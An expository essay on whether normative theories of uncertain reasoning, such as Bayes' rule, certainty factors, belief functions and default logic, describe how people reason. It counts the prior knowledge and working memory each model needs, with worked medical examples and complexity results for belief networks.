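# Normative models of reasoning under uncertainty as models of human reasoning, and what psychological data can say about the norms

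## Normative models and descriptions of human reasoning

People draw most of their conclusions under uncertainty. A doctor reads a test that is sometimes wrong, and a juror hears a witness who may be mistaken. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have built several formal theories of how to reason well in such cases, of which probability theory is the oldest and best known. Psychologists study how people actually reason. In 1990 the psychologist Thomas Shultz, of McGill University, suggested that the formal theories could supply hypotheses about actual reasoning, and that findings about actual reasoning might in turn inform the formal theories.

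A normative model is a theory of how people ought to reason or judge, given certain information, while a descriptive model is a theory of how they actually do. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, sets out how researchers who study judgment usually distinguish the two. Norms are criteria for evaluation, and their defenders have to justify them by philosophical and mathematical argument, independently of what people do. In one of his examples, someone gives X a probability of 0.6 of winning a competition and Y a probability of 0.7. If only one of them can win, the mistake is clear without a survey, because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Researchers call a departure from a norm a bias when it is systematic rather than random. Baron uses a third term, prescriptive models, for designs that help people do better, such as teaching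 them a useful shortcut.

Baron points out that most norms of this kind specify which answers are right but not how to reach them. A descriptive model can likewise specify which answers people give without specifying how they reach them. A descriptive model that also specifies the mental steps is a process model.

### Bayes' rule

Much of the psychological work concerns a single theorem of probability theory, Bayes' rule, which covers the revision of a belief when new evidence arrives. Let H be a hypothesis and D the evidence, and read the upright bar as "given":

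P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / [P(D|H) × P(H) + P(D|not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before one considers the evidence. P(H|D) is the posterior probability, which the hypothesis should have afterward.

The usual exercise is the mammography problem, given here with the figures from *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*. Among women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of testing positive, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. The task is to find the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Bayes' rule gives 0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99), or 7.8%. Most people expect a much higher figure, but the result is easier to understand with counts. Among 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of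 the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive, so only 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive have cancer.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, which here is 80 / 9.6, or about 8.3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives odds of 8.3 to 99, which is again a probability of 7.8%. A second positive test with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 8.3 again and raise the probability to about 41%. This holds only if the two tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the woman has cancer, knowing one result does not help predict the other. If a harmless cyst tends to set off both tests, they are not conditionally independent and 41% is too high.

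People do badly at such problems. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which only about 4% of people solve them when the numbers are given as conditional probabilities, as they are here.

### One theory in three roles

If Bayes' rule is proposed as a norm, the claim is that a doctor facing the mammography problem ought to answer 7.8%. If it is proposed as a description, the claim is that her answers will be close to the rule's and will change as the rule requires when the prior or the error rates change. If it is proposed as a process model, the claim is stronger, because she must also retrieve a prior, weigh it by the likelihoods and divide. The formula is the same in all three cases, but different evidence would count against each claim. The 4% counts against the description, at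 least for problems in this format, but is not evidence about what the doctor should have answered.

Researchers often treat the second claim as if it established the third. Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, trace much of this confusion to the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr said a mind can be analyzed: the problem it has to solve, the algorithm that solves it, and the neural machinery that runs the algorithm. A good fit between a Bayesian model and people's behavior may show only that people solve the problem well. Consider two models of how a person decides whether a briefly flashed pattern belongs to category A or B. In one, the person computes the probability of each category from a prior and likelihoods. In the other, she compares the strength of an internal signal with a threshold, without using Bayes' rule. The two models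 can produce identical answers, in which case accuracy can't distinguish them. Xue and Rahnev propose varying a simple task widely, for instance with four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, which makes 64 conditions in which the models might predict different answers. For people's confidence in what they saw, comparisons have so far favored models without Bayes' rule, though Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary. They add that even repeated failures of this sort would not rule out Bayesian models as accounts of the problem.

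Researchers disagree about how much a theory must contain to count as a process model. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, asked 62 researchers which of 116 cognitive models were process models, and agreement was poor (a kappa of .27, where .60 is the benchmark for good). They propose that a process model needs at least one intermediate stage between input and output, that others must be able to test its predictions about that stage, and that the stage must connect with what psychologists know about human capacities, including memory. Prospect theory, a well-known descriptive model of choices between gambles, fails the first requirement because it multiplies subjective payoffs by subjective probabilities without specifying in what order, if any, the mind does so. The priority heuristic, a rule on which people compare gambles one feature at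 a time, specifies its steps, but studies of how people search for information supported its predicted choices and not those steps. Correctly predicting people's answers is therefore weak evidence that a theory describes how they reach them, even if its inventors meant it as a process model.

### From yardstick to description

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists used logic and probability mainly to mark answers right or wrong. Philosophers call the underlying view the Standard Picture. According to *Reason and Rationality*, it holds that the proper norms of reasoning derive from formal theories such as logic, probability theory and decision theory. Psychologists also used probability theory early on to describe how people reason. In the 1960s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers concluded that people revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule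 requires, but too slowly. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people could be led to attend to the evidence in front of them and neglect the base rate, the equivalent of the 1% above. They called such results discouraging for anyone who hoped to see people as intuitive statisticians, and psychologists went back to treating Bayes' rule as a standard that people failed to meet.

Normative models returned as descriptions of human reasoning in the late 1980s, when Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule to work out how any intelligent creature should generalize from one object to another. His solution accounted for patterns in how people and other animals generalize. John Anderson turned this into a general method of identifying the problem the mind has to solve, deriving the best solution, and checking whether people behave accordingly. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater applied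 the method to a task on which most people commit a classic error of logic. They showed that the "wrong" answers are what a Bayesian seeking informative evidence would give, provided she assumes that any given property is rare. Answers that are mistakes by the standard of logic can therefore look sensible under a probabilistic description.

That does not settle whether they are correct. Elqayam and Over (2016) note in *From Is to Ought* that choosing between normative standards is difficult, and that critics object to basing the choice on how people behave.

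Researchers now commonly use probability as a working description of everyday inference. In three experiments, *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) compared people's judgments with those of a program that builds a small probabilistic model of each situation. The program's answers matched people's about as closely as people's answers matched each other's. This result strongly supports the program as a description of people's answers, but it doesn't show whether people reach those answers by the same steps.

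A Bayesian model can fit human reasoning well without implying that the reasoning is rational. In a 2016 talk at UC Irvine, *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited*, the psychologist Sean Tauber distinguished Bayesian models that serve as a standard of optimal inference from those that merely express a psychological theory, with no implication that the thinking is rational. Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017) published a paper with the same title. Levy (2023) goes further in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, arguing that such models cannot show people to be rational by Bayesian standards, mainly because the models rely on approximations. Researchers have not settled on one interpretation of Bayesian models. The passages collected in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) range from claims that the brain itself computes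 with uncertainty to claims that Bayesian modeling is a useful framework for theorists.

### The candidates

Probability theory assigns every proposition a number between 0 and 1. The numbers for a proposition and its denial add up to 1, and Bayes' rule governs how they change. Other theories were also available to Shultz in 1990.

A certainty factor is a number from -1 to 1 that represents how strongly evidence counts against or for a conclusion. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed certainty factors at Stanford in the 1970s for MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections. Expert systems are programs that imitate a specialist's advice by chaining together if-then rules.

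Belief functions, from the theory of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, let a person assign support to a set of hypotheses without dividing it among the members. If a laboratory stain shows that one of four bacteria is present but gives no evidence about which one, the support goes to the set of four as a whole.

Fuzzy logic deals with vague words. MYCIN, for example, asked its users whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and in fuzzy logic a dose can be adequate to a degree. The related possibility theory grades hypotheses by how compatible they are with the available information. In this theory, "A or B" is as possible as the more possible of the two, so joining many alternatives of low possibility with "or" never produces a hypothesis of high possibility.

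Logics of default rules mostly don't use numbers. A default rule holds normally but allows exceptions, such as "birds normally fly". Reasoning with such rules is nonmonotonic: new information can lead a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion while keeping every premise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia hears that her thermometer reads 85° Fahrenheit and concludes that it is warm enough to eat in the garden. Then she learns that someone had moved the thermometer above the oven where her pasta is boiling. She still believes that the thermometer reads 85°, but withdraws her conclusion.

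Some of these theories are related. Work from 1986 had already shown that certainty factors agree with probability theory under restricted assumptions, and that one version of them is a special case of the Dempster-Shafer theory. An experiment that supports one theory may therefore support a related one just as much.

### Shultz's proposal

Certainty factors were devised for medical software, but they also suited psychologists, who were already using if-then rules to simulate human thinking. In *Propagating Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Modelling*, a conference paper that also circulates as *Managing Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Modeling*, Shultz (1990) found it curious that so few of these simulations represented uncertainty, even though everyone granted that much human knowledge is uncertain. Once a simulation includes uncertainty, two questions arise almost every time a rule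 fires: how far doubt about the rule's conditions should weaken its conclusion, and how to combine two rules that bear on the same conclusion. Errors in handling either one accumulate as one rule feeds the next. Certainty factors provided ready-made answers to both questions.

They also require little information. A full Bayesian analysis needs prior probabilities and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and Shultz thought it unlikely that people typically have these. At most, ordinary reasoners can be expected to know, even implicitly, how certain they are that a rule's conditions hold and how certain its conclusion would be if they did. The theory's origins were also partly psychological. According to *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), Shortliffe and Buchanan started from experts' intuitive notions of belief and certainty, which they recorded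 on a scale from 1 to 10.

It is less clear that certainty factors were ever a norm. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the builders of MYCIN recall that the philosopher Patrick Suppes pressed them to say whether they were modeling how expert physicians do think or how they ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could follow. The numbers they used therefore mixed reasons to believe with reasons to act. For example, the rule that suggested treating a burned patient for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* carried extra weight because the infection is so often fatal. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later concluded that belief networks, which rest on probability theory, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. The formulas could still describe how people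 combine uncertain evidence, and Shultz, who tested them on students' ratings, treated that as a separate question.

In the last four sentences of the paper, he proposes that any of the normative models of reasoning under uncertainty could be a candidate description of how ordinary people reason. Some might be ruled out because they require more prior knowledge or working memory (the small store in which people hold and change information while thinking) than people have. The remaining models could inspire psychological research. Conversely, psychological evidence might "inspire or at least constrain" the study of the norms.

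Shultz offers no argument for that last step, and the "at least" is odd, because it is harder for evidence about people to constrain a norm than to inspire one. Anyone can get the idea for a formal theory from watching people reason and then defend it on other grounds. But counting such evidence against a norm conflicts with Baron's requirement that norms be justified independently of it.

The two tests in the elimination step also differ in what they can rule out. If the right answer depends on a prior that a person neither has nor can estimate, her answers will match the norm only by luck, so a lack of knowledge counts against a model even as a description of answers. A shortage of working memory counts against it only as an account of the steps, because she may reach the same answers by a method that needs less memory, as with the threshold and the flashed pattern. People's reports of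 their own thinking are weaker evidence than either test. Shultz discusses a study in which three expert physicians thought aloud through a difficult case. They seldom put a number on a likelihood, and instead called things likely or unlikely, or one thing more likely than another. Shultz did not take this as a reason to discard numerical models, because psychologists have successful mathematical accounts of many phenomena in which nobody consciously does the mathematics.

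## Counting the prior knowledge each model needs

Shultz would discard a model that requires more prior knowledge than people have. For most of the candidates, this requirement is easy to count. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has a certain disease and can check ten findings, such as fever or a rash, each either present or absent. The count is how many numbers she must have before the patient arrives to interpret any combination of findings.

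With probability theory alone, she needs a full joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the disease and the ten findings. These are eleven yes/no facts, so there are 2^11 = 2,048 combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the last follows from the rest, and she needs 2^11 − 1 = 2,047 numbers.

If the findings are conditionally independent, she needs only 21 numbers. One is the prior probability of the disease. The other twenty are how often each finding occurs in people with the disease and in people without it. Every joint probability follows from these by multiplication.

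A causal network falls between the two. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes, or parents. A yes/no item with k yes/no parents needs 2^k numbers, one for each combination of the parents. If the only arrows run from the disease to the findings, the total is 21 as before. Suppose that fever causes sweating, headache and a fast pulse, whether or not the disease caused the fever. Each of those three findings then has two parents, the disease and fever, and needs four numbers instead of two, so the total rises to 27. If every finding depends on the disease and on all the findings before it, the tables contain 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 numbers, which is 2,047 again.

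With certainty factors, the doctor needs ten numbers, one for each rule of the form "if the patient has this finding, then the disease". In terms of odds, the earlier 21 numbers amount to the prior plus two likelihood ratios per finding, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. The ten rules leave out the prior, and a rule about fever has no effect when the patient has no fever. The doctor would need ten more rules for absent findings to count against the disease.

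| Numbers needed | 5 findings | 10 findings | 20 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint distribution | 63 | 2,047 | 2,097,151 |
| Causal network where each finding after the first also depends on one other finding | 19 | 39 | 79 |
| Conditionally independent findings | 11 | 21 | 41 |
| Certainty factors, one rule per finding | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The other candidates differ most when there are several rival hypotheses. Suppose exactly one of four bacteria is causing an infection. Probability theory requires three numbers, because the fourth follows from them. A belief function can give support to any set of the bacteria, and four bacteria form 15 non-empty sets, so it may need up to 14 free numbers. It can also need far fewer. If a test points with strength 0.7 to one or other of two bacteria and leaves the rest of the support uncommitted, a single number describes the result. A possibility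 measure needs four degrees, one per bacterium, because any set is as possible as its most possible member. By convention the highest degree is 1, so only three are free. Default rules need no numbers, only an ordering, such as that the cause is normally the first bacterium, failing that the second, and so on.

### What a small count assumes

A model that needs few numbers may depend on a strong assumption, so a small count is not enough reason to prefer it. Suppose three findings each have the likelihood ratio of 8.3 from the mammography problem, and the prior is again 1%. If the findings are conditionally independent, a patient with all three has the disease with a probability of about 85%. But if the three always occur together, because one inflammation produces them all, the second and third provide no further evidence and the probability is still 7.8%. A doctor who assumed independence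 in that case would be badly wrong even though each of her numbers was accurate. The full joint distribution avoids this error only because its 2,047 numbers cover every way the findings might be related.

Other small counts have drawbacks too. An ordering of four bacteria doesn't indicate whether two weak signs of one should outweigh a strong sign of another. Three probabilities are fewer than 14 degrees of support, but with them the doctor must divide her belief among the bacteria even when the evidence gives her no reason to divide it one way rather than another. And the count for a causal network omits the prior knowledge needed to decide which arrows to leave out.

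### Harman's storage argument

The philosopher Gilbert Harman used a count of this kind against probabilistic reasoning in his book *Change in View* (1986). Someone who updates by conditional probabilities must have a probability for A given E before she learns E, because that becomes her new probability for A. Since she can't tell what she will learn, she needs prior probabilities for A in conjunction with all sorts of possible evidence, and Harman called the result a "combinatorial explosion". In Feldman's (1989) summary of the argument, nobody could represent so many propositions in her head. Harman concluded that explicit belief is mostly all-or-nothing. He used the argument to support a theory that he found hard to classify as normative or descriptive, whereas Shultz proposed counting knowledge only to rule out descriptions of how people reason.

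The storage needed grows fast with the number of findings. The doctor has ten findings, and each may be present, absent or not yet checked, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible states of information. That would already be too many for her to store a probability of disease for each one.

She does not have to store the 59,049 answers, because she can work out any of them from the 21 numbers when she needs it. She starts with the prior odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio of each finding she has checked. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, makes a general version of this reply. The explosion occurs in the worst case, where every belief bears directly on every other, and he grants that Harman would be right about such a system. Most beliefs are not connected so densely. Millgram's beliefs about his corner grocery bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he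 buys his newspaper at the grocery. Once he is sure that the paper is a genuine *New York Times*, the grocery no longer matters. A network can represent this with small tables as long as each belief has few parents.

Millgram offers an example, not data, for the claim that beliefs are sparsely connected, but the claim is plausible, and it is enough to defeat the argument from storage. Computing the answers also takes time, but that is a separate problem. The count does rule out a full joint distribution stored as a table, because nobody has 2,047 separate numbers for a disease and ten symptoms, let alone two million for a disease and twenty.

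Perhaps people don't store the network either. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* describes a program in which a language model reads a short story about a sports event, retrieves background knowledge that seems relevant, and proposes which factors depend on which. The program then turns this into a small probabilistic model and calculates with it. In the last of the three experiments, the stories included new considerations that other participants had made up, so no fixed network could have contained them all. The program still matched people's judgments better than language models did alone. Each small model contains few numbers, but the language model that supplies them draws on a vast amount of statistical knowledge. Generating a model on demand therefore reduces what the reasoner must have ready for each problem, but it doesn't tell us how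 much she must know to generate it.

### Lacking a prior and ignoring one

Base-rate neglect is the best-known evidence that seems to support Shultz's claim that people lack the necessary probabilities. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) cite David Eddy's 1982 report that 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer to the mammography problem between 70% and 80%. These answers are close to the test's 80% detection rate, as if the 1% base rate did not matter.

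People with technical training make the same error. Elsaesser (1987), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, gave seven such problems to about 50 technical staff at MITRE, an American research organization, and most chose the answer that results from neglecting the prior. A second group of about 50 received the same problems with a short explanation, in words, of how much the evidence should change the probability, and their answers were closer to the correct range.

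But the problems in these studies stated the prior, so the results show that people often fail to use a base rate even when they have been given it. Two older findings that Elsaesser recounts suggest that people can still use the prior. Kahneman and Tversky found that people use it correctly when they have no other information, but effectively ignore it once they read a description of the individual, even a totally uninformative one. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people become sensitive to priors when they work through a series of problems that differ only in the priors and in the reliability of the evidence.

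Shultz noted that people tend to ignore priors "even if they are well aware of them", and added the lack of knowledge as a separate consideration. People's neglect of priors gives some support to certainty factors as a description of human reasoning, since certainty factors leave out the prior, but this support does not depend on how much prior knowledge each model needs.

### Numbers from experience

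People may also have the relevant knowledge in a form other than probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an experienced physician in a society without writing. In her lifetime she has seen 1,000 people, of whom 10 had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the 990 others. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance of disease, which is 8 / (8 + 95), or 7.8%. She doesn't need to remember the base rate because these counts already reflect it. Sick people are a small share of those with the symptom partly because the disease is rare. Counts built up from cases as they are encountered are called natural frequencies. The advantage disappears if someone studies 100 sick people and 100 healthy ones, because they would then need to learn the base rate separately.

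To test whether this format helps, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem twice, in different versions, at sessions a week apart. Some versions used probabilities and others used counts such as "8 out of 10". Within each format, one version gave the usual three figures (the base rate and the rates of positive results among the sick and the healthy), and a shorter one gave only the two figures needed for the answer. The researchers classed a solution as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a Bayesian method. With probabilities, 16% of solutions were Bayesian in the usual version and 28% in the shorter one. With counts, the percentages were 46% and 50%.

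The students' notes also show that they left out the base rate more often with probabilities than with counts. In the usual version with probabilities, 129 of 433 solutions relied entirely or almost entirely on the rates of positive results, compared with 59 of 445 in the version with counts. In a smaller second study, percentages of a group ("1% of women") helped no more than probabilities of a single event, as expected if counts help because they already include the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found the effect in doctors too, who reached the Bayesian answer 46% of the time when given frequencies.

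These experiments are strong evidence that people can reason better than their answers to problems stated in probabilities suggest. They are weaker evidence about what people know, because the students read the counts on paper instead of collecting them. For evidence about what people know, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage rely on other research, which found that people are sensitive to how often words and letters occur, and that foraging bumblebees and ducks are sensitive to how often they find food.

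Their analysis also covers only one finding at a time. Suppose the physician learns of a second symptom with the same counts, conditionally independent of the first. If she multiplies the two ratios of 8 to 95, she concludes that a patient with both symptoms has a 0.7% chance of being ill, far less than with one symptom, because she has counted the rarity of the disease twice. The right answer is about 41%, as for two positive mammograms, and she needs the base rate to reach it. She could instead keep a separate count for every combination of symptoms, with and without the disease, but ten symptoms would require 2,048 counts, and 1,000 patients would leave most of them at zero. Experience can therefore supply the numbers for a model with a simple structure, but not for the full joint distribution.

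### Everyday predictions

People may know more about frequencies than they can put into words, so counting only the figures they can state would miss some of their knowledge. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, looked for such knowledge by asking people to predict, for example, the total gross of a movie that has taken in $10 million so far, or the lifespan of a man who is now 39. Each student in two groups of undergraduates (208 and 142) made one prediction on each of five topics, and the starting values varied between students.

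The Bayesian answer depends on how the totals are distributed in the world. Let t be the amount so far and T the total. Then

P(T|t) ∝ P(t|T) × P(T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(T) is the prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that one is equally likely to come across a movie or a man at any stage, which makes P(t|T) equal to 1/T for any t up to T. As the best guess they took the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

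Different priors lead to different prediction rules. Movie earnings follow a power law, in which most totals are small and a few are huge, so the best guess for a movie's total is always about 1.5 times what it has earned so far. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess is about 75 for a young man, but for a very old man it is slightly more than his present age. The best guess for the length of a pharaoh's reign is the reign so far plus a fixed number of years.

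The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for life spans, movie earnings, movie running times, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives. They were also close for cakes, whose baking times follow no simple formula. For pharaohs' reigns, the predictions fitted the right kind of rule, which adds a fixed number of years, but the number was about twelve instead of the roughly six and a half that the historical data imply. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which accounts for the error.

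Most of the priors came from public records, so the researchers could not adjust them to fit the answers. This is good evidence that the students as a group knew how these quantities are distributed, but it is less clear that any single student did. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply also titled *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, simulated people who each remember just two examples of a topic. Each simulated person discards any example smaller than the amount so far and answers with the smallest that remains. If none remains, she adds 30% to the amount so far. The medians of these simulated groups fitted the data better than the Bayesian model on six of the eight topics. The rule failed for a 96-year-old man, predicting that he would live to 125, but adding 3% instead fixed that. On this account, each person needs to remember only two numbers per topic, and the accuracy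 comes from pooling many people's answers.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested the two accounts by having 35 people make 20 predictions on each of eight topics, with each answer determining the next question. If someone predicted that a man would live to 80, the next man's age was a random number up to 80. Someone who remembers only two life spans should soon give the smaller of the two every time. Someone who knows the whole distribution, and whose answers vary in line with the Bayesian probabilities, should eventually give answers distributed like her prior. On six topics with known distributions, the Bayesian predictions missed the observed answers by 11.1 on average and the two-example model's by 30.1, although the two-example model did slightly better for poems and life spans. The test assumes that people recall the same two examples each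 time. Someone who recalled different ones would also vary her answers, but she would then have more than two in memory.

So Shultz's claim looks too strong for familiar quantities. It is more plausible for something like a rare disease, of which most people have seen no cases. Even for familiar quantities, a good prior does not explain every prediction. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) examined 401 predictions that 39 forecasters made about when a wave of COVID-19 would peak. The forecasters could consult daily case counts and revise their predictions as the wave went on. Orr provisionally concludes that the everyday-prediction model is incomplete, because it does not account for information such as case counts and does not handle repeated predictions of a single event. He illustrates the second problem with a train passenger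 who keeps predicting a 50-minute trip. To fit her answers 41, 47 and 49 minutes into the trip, the median of her prior has to fall from 50 to 44 to 32 minutes, although she has learned nothing new about the route.

### Where priors come from

Researchers can't just ask people for their priors, because the probabilities people state are often incoherent (*PriorProbe*, 2026). Instead, they usually assume that a person reasons by Bayes' rule and infer her prior from her behavior, but a prior inferred this way is not evidence that she does reason by Bayes' rule. Griffiths and Tenenbaum mostly avoided this problem by using public records. The exception was time spent on hold, for which they had no agreed distribution and chose the prior that best fitted people's predictions.

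A person's prior can come from a belief they have just formed about something similar. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked through three tasks with an AI system and reported how accurate they thought it was. They carried part of their estimate from one task into the next, whether or not it applied there. Those whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher.

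Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students who predicted the reigns of pharaohs may have done something similar, starting from the reigns of modern monarchs and not shortening them enough. A doctor facing an unfamiliar disease could likewise borrow a prior from similar diseases, but the prior might have the right shape and the wrong average.

People also seem to have general expectations about how the world is arranged. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews evidence that people infer causes from samples too small for standard statistical tests, and that their prior beliefs influence what they infer. Models with a prior that favors few, strong causes match people's judgments better than models without such a prior. Fewer causes mean fewer arrows in a causal network, so people may approach a new problem already assuming that the network is small.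 If so, they would be most likely to err when an effect has many weak causes.

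## Counting the memory and computation each model needs

Shultz's other test concerns working memory. A doctor may know every number a model requires and still be unable to do the calculation in her head, because she would have to hold too much in memory at once or because it would take too long. Memory and time should be counted separately, since some calculations need little memory but would take hours.

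### How much people can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can remember about seven items for a short time, though he meant the number loosely. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed many kinds of experiment and put the limit at about four chunks, with a range of three to five. A chunk is anything a person remembers as a unit. The letters IBM, for example, are one chunk for someone who knows the company and three for someone who doesn't. The estimate holds when people cannot rehearse the material or regroup it into larger chunks. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still use three or four, but note that this is approximate and presumably varies between individuals. The limit also varies with the material. Studies cited in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*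 found that people can recall around eight digits but only one or two shaded cubes.

Reasoning requires people to relate items to each other as well as to remember them. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can relate at once. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For instance, a drug might help the young more than the old, and the size of that difference might depend on sex. According to a news report on the study, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), 30 academics used to such data looked at graphs of made-up variables and completed sentences describing them. The researchers chose unfamiliar material so that nobody could break the problem into familiar chunks. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on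 five-way interactions people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process about four variables together at most. Because the graphs came with the sentences, the difficulty lay in relating the variables and not just in remembering them.

Chunking makes these limits hard to apply to experts. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan mention a man who could repeat about 80 digits after a year of practice at grouping them. A doctor who recognizes fever, headache and a stiff neck as one familiar pattern may likewise need only one chunk for all three. People can also write down more than they can hold in memory. The limit of about four therefore applies to unaided reasoning about unfamiliar material.

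### Counting what a calculation must hold

The doctor with ten conditionally independent findings multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio after another. After each multiplication she can forget both the finding and the old odds, so she never needs to remember more than the current odds and one ratio. A hundred findings would take longer but require no more memory, and she could take them in any order.

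The calculation gets harder when findings are linked, as in the earlier causal network where fever can also cause sweating, headache and a fast pulse. If she has taken the patient's temperature, she has to remember the result along with the odds, because it affects the likelihood ratio for sweating. If she hasn't, she has to replace the odds with four numbers, one for each combination of disease or no disease with fever or no fever. Each symptom changes all four by different factors, and she can't add up the two numbers for disease and the two for no disease until she has included the last symptom. A second unobserved cause linked to the same symptoms would raise the total to eight numbers, and nine such causes in all would raise it to 1,024.

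She could save memory by going through the 1,024 combinations one by one and adding each result to a running total. Then she would have to hold only the totals, the current result and her place in the list. But at ten seconds per combination this would take almost three hours.

The other candidate models can be counted in the same way. The table assumes that exactly one of four bacteria is causing an infection.

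| Model | Carried from one finding to the next | Work when a new finding arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, with conditionally independent findings | 4 numbers | 4 multiplications, then rescaling |
| Certainty factors | 4 numbers | One combination for each bacterium that the finding bears on |
| Possibility measures | 4 numbers | 4 comparisons, keeping the lower degree each time, then rescaling |
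| Belief functions | Up to 15 numbers | Up to 225 multiplications |
| Default rules | An ordering of the 4 | A check for exceptions |

Belief functions need the most computation because Dempster's rule for combining evidence pairs every set of bacteria that already has support with every set the new evidence supports, which can mean 15 × 15 = 225 pairs. The rule needs much less computation when each piece of evidence supports only one set. The counts for the other numerical models are so similar that limits on working memory are no reason to prefer certainty factors to probability, provided that the findings are conditionally independent.

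### Why inference can be intractable

Causal networks are one kind of belief network. The arrows in a belief network show which items depend directly on which others, and need not represent causes. Calculating probabilities in such a network can take far longer than its size suggests. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

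An example shows why belief networks raise this difficulty. A host has 30 possible guests and 100 conditions, each about three people, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". The host wants to know whether any guest list meets all the conditions. Checking one list is quick, but there are 2^30 (about a billion) possible lists, and problems of this kind are NP-hard.

The host can turn the question into a belief network. Each guest is an item with a one-half probability of coming. Each condition is an item whose parents are the three guests it mentions, and it is true if they satisfy it. A chain of 99 more items then combines the conditions. The first is true if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, the second if condition 3 also holds, and so on. The probability that the last item is true equals the number of acceptable lists divided by 2^30. A fast method for calculating probabilities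 in any belief network would therefore show whether an acceptable list exists, so exact inference is NP-hard too. The tables in this network contain only 1,226 numbers (30 for the guests, 800 for the conditions and 396 for the chain), so the difficulty does not come from a lack of stored knowledge.

Approximate answers can be just as hard to compute. Suppose a method could always estimate a conditional probability with an error of less than 0.5. The host uses it to estimate the probability that Ann comes, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability must be above zero, so some acceptable list includes Ann, and the host invites her. If the estimate is lower, the true probability must be below 1, so some acceptable list excludes Ann, and the host leaves her out. The host then does the same for Bob, given the decision about Ann. After 30 estimates,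 the host has a complete list to check, and if it fails, no acceptable list exists. So even a method this inaccurate would solve the guest problem. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* credits the proof for exact inference to Cooper in 1990 and the proof for approximate inference to Dagum and Luby in 1993.

These results concern the worst case. A particular network may be easy, but realistic ones are not always easy. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper from the 1980s, Horvitz (2013) noted that medicine often requires multiply connected networks, in which more than one path joins the same two items, and that exact inference in these is NP-hard in general. The doctor's network is of this type, because the disease can cause sweating both directly and through fever, and it is easy only because it is small.

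No item in the guest network has more than three parents, but inference in networks with this limit is still NP-hard. The sparse connections between beliefs that Millgram invoked against Harman therefore solve the problem of storage but not the problem of computation.

### Approximation and restriction

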